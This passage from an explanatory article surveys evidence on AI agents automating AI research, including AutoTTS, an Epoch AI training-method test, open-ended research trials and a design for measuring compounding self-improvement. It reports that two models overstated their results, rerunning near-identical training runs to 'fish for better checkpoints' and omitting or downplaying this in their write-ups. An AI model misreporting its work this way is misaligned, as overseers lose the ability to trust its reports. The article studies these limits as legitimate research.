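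AutoTTS avoids some of these problems. It saves and scores the controller from every round, so the agent can't lose a good one by replacing it with a worse one. But random search did well in this test, which makes the lack of a parameter search in AutoTTS a more serious gap.

The same study also offers some support for putting effort into environments. In one variation, the researchers told agents to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time, log each result and keep the last 15 minutes for final checks. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 2.25× to 8.61×, while GPT-5.4 improved only from 5.08× to 5.51×. Both remained below the automatic search.

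### Research with expensive trials or no clear score

A numerical score is less helpful when each trial takes a lot of compute and the agent has to devise the approach itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

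On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown, the figure was 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups overstated the results. The models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. While working, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted its own repeats. Claude Code had less opportunity to overstate its results in AutoTTS, because separate software calculated the scores and people ran the held-out tests.

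Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper also did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method. So coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no automatic score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personality traits of language models and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data has become unreliable. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

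The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier work, repaired faulty GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' early approaches, but the agents dropped these ideas after small tests. The agent working on personality traits planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

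AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but this feedback didn't save the projects. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, although both had more than half of their model budget left at the end. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool had similar problems.

This evidence is limited because the study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the criticisms were specific, and the AI reviewers made many of the same ones.

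In AutoTTS, people had already made most of the decisions that these agents handled badly, including what evidence would answer the question and how large an experiment needed to be. The software ran each controller 7,680 times at every value of β (30 problems × four models × 64 repetitions), so Claude Code didn't have to judge an idea from a tiny test.

Agents can also choose their own questions, but the results so far are modest. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent went from choosing a question to finishing a paper five times. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline reviews for a workshop, but rated them low on novelty and generality. People still set the research area in one or two sentences, and changing those sentences changed the kind of research the agent did.

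Figures from OpenAI, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, show similar differences between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. These limits may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

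### What it means for AI improving AI

AutoTTS is an example of AI improving AI, but only in a limited sense. Claude Code wrote a program that lets Qwen3 models, which are smaller and come from another company, answer questions with fewer tokens. The models themselves didn't change, and Claude Code was no more capable in the fifth round than in the first, though it had more results to read.

According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI described similar help in July 2026, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

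CMC couldn't easily improve Claude Code, the agent that wrote it, because CMC's vote requires answers that match exactly, and Claude Code mainly writes programs. The study didn't test a cycle in which an improved agent makes further improvements.

Forecasts of very fast AI progress often depend on such a cycle, with each improvement making the next one larger, faster or cheaper. An experiment could look for this compounding effect as follows:

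1. An agent searches for a change to its own tools, instructions or use of tokens.
2. Researchers install the best change and check on new tasks that it helps.
3. The original agent and the improved one each run the same new search several times, with the same budget and the same amount of human help.
4. If the improved agent reliably finds better changes, the researchers install its best one and repeat the comparison.

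Comparing the two agents is essential because an agent that never changes can also produce a series of improvements by continuing to search. The later gains also have to stay large. Three cycles that each made an agent 1.5 times as efficient would make it about 3.4 times as efficient overall. With gains of 1.5, 1.1 and 1.02 times, the total would be only about 1.7 times, and further cycles would probably add little.

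Some existing systems come closer to this than AutoTTS does. Kirgis and colleagues list the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify their own code and are selected based on their scores on programming tests. Parts of its search process stay fixed, so the agents can't improve everything that affects their progress.

The work that remains for people also limits how much an agent can speed up research. If a share s of a project's time goes to tasks that an agent makes k times faster, the whole project becomes

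1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast. For example, if designing and testing controllers takes 30% of the time, doing it instantly would make the project only 1.43 times as fast. Zheng and colleagues don't report how long they spent on the environment, the instructions and the analysis, so this can't be calculated for AutoTTS.

A separate project by Epoch AI could help with such estimates across the field. It divides a leading AI company's research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Claude Code's part in AutoTTS would cover only a few tasks on a list like this.

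However, AI may be able to speed up its own development without full automation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies comes from open-ended research and how much from improving well-defined scores. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents could speed up development considerably by running many searches like AutoTTS, even if people still choose the questions.
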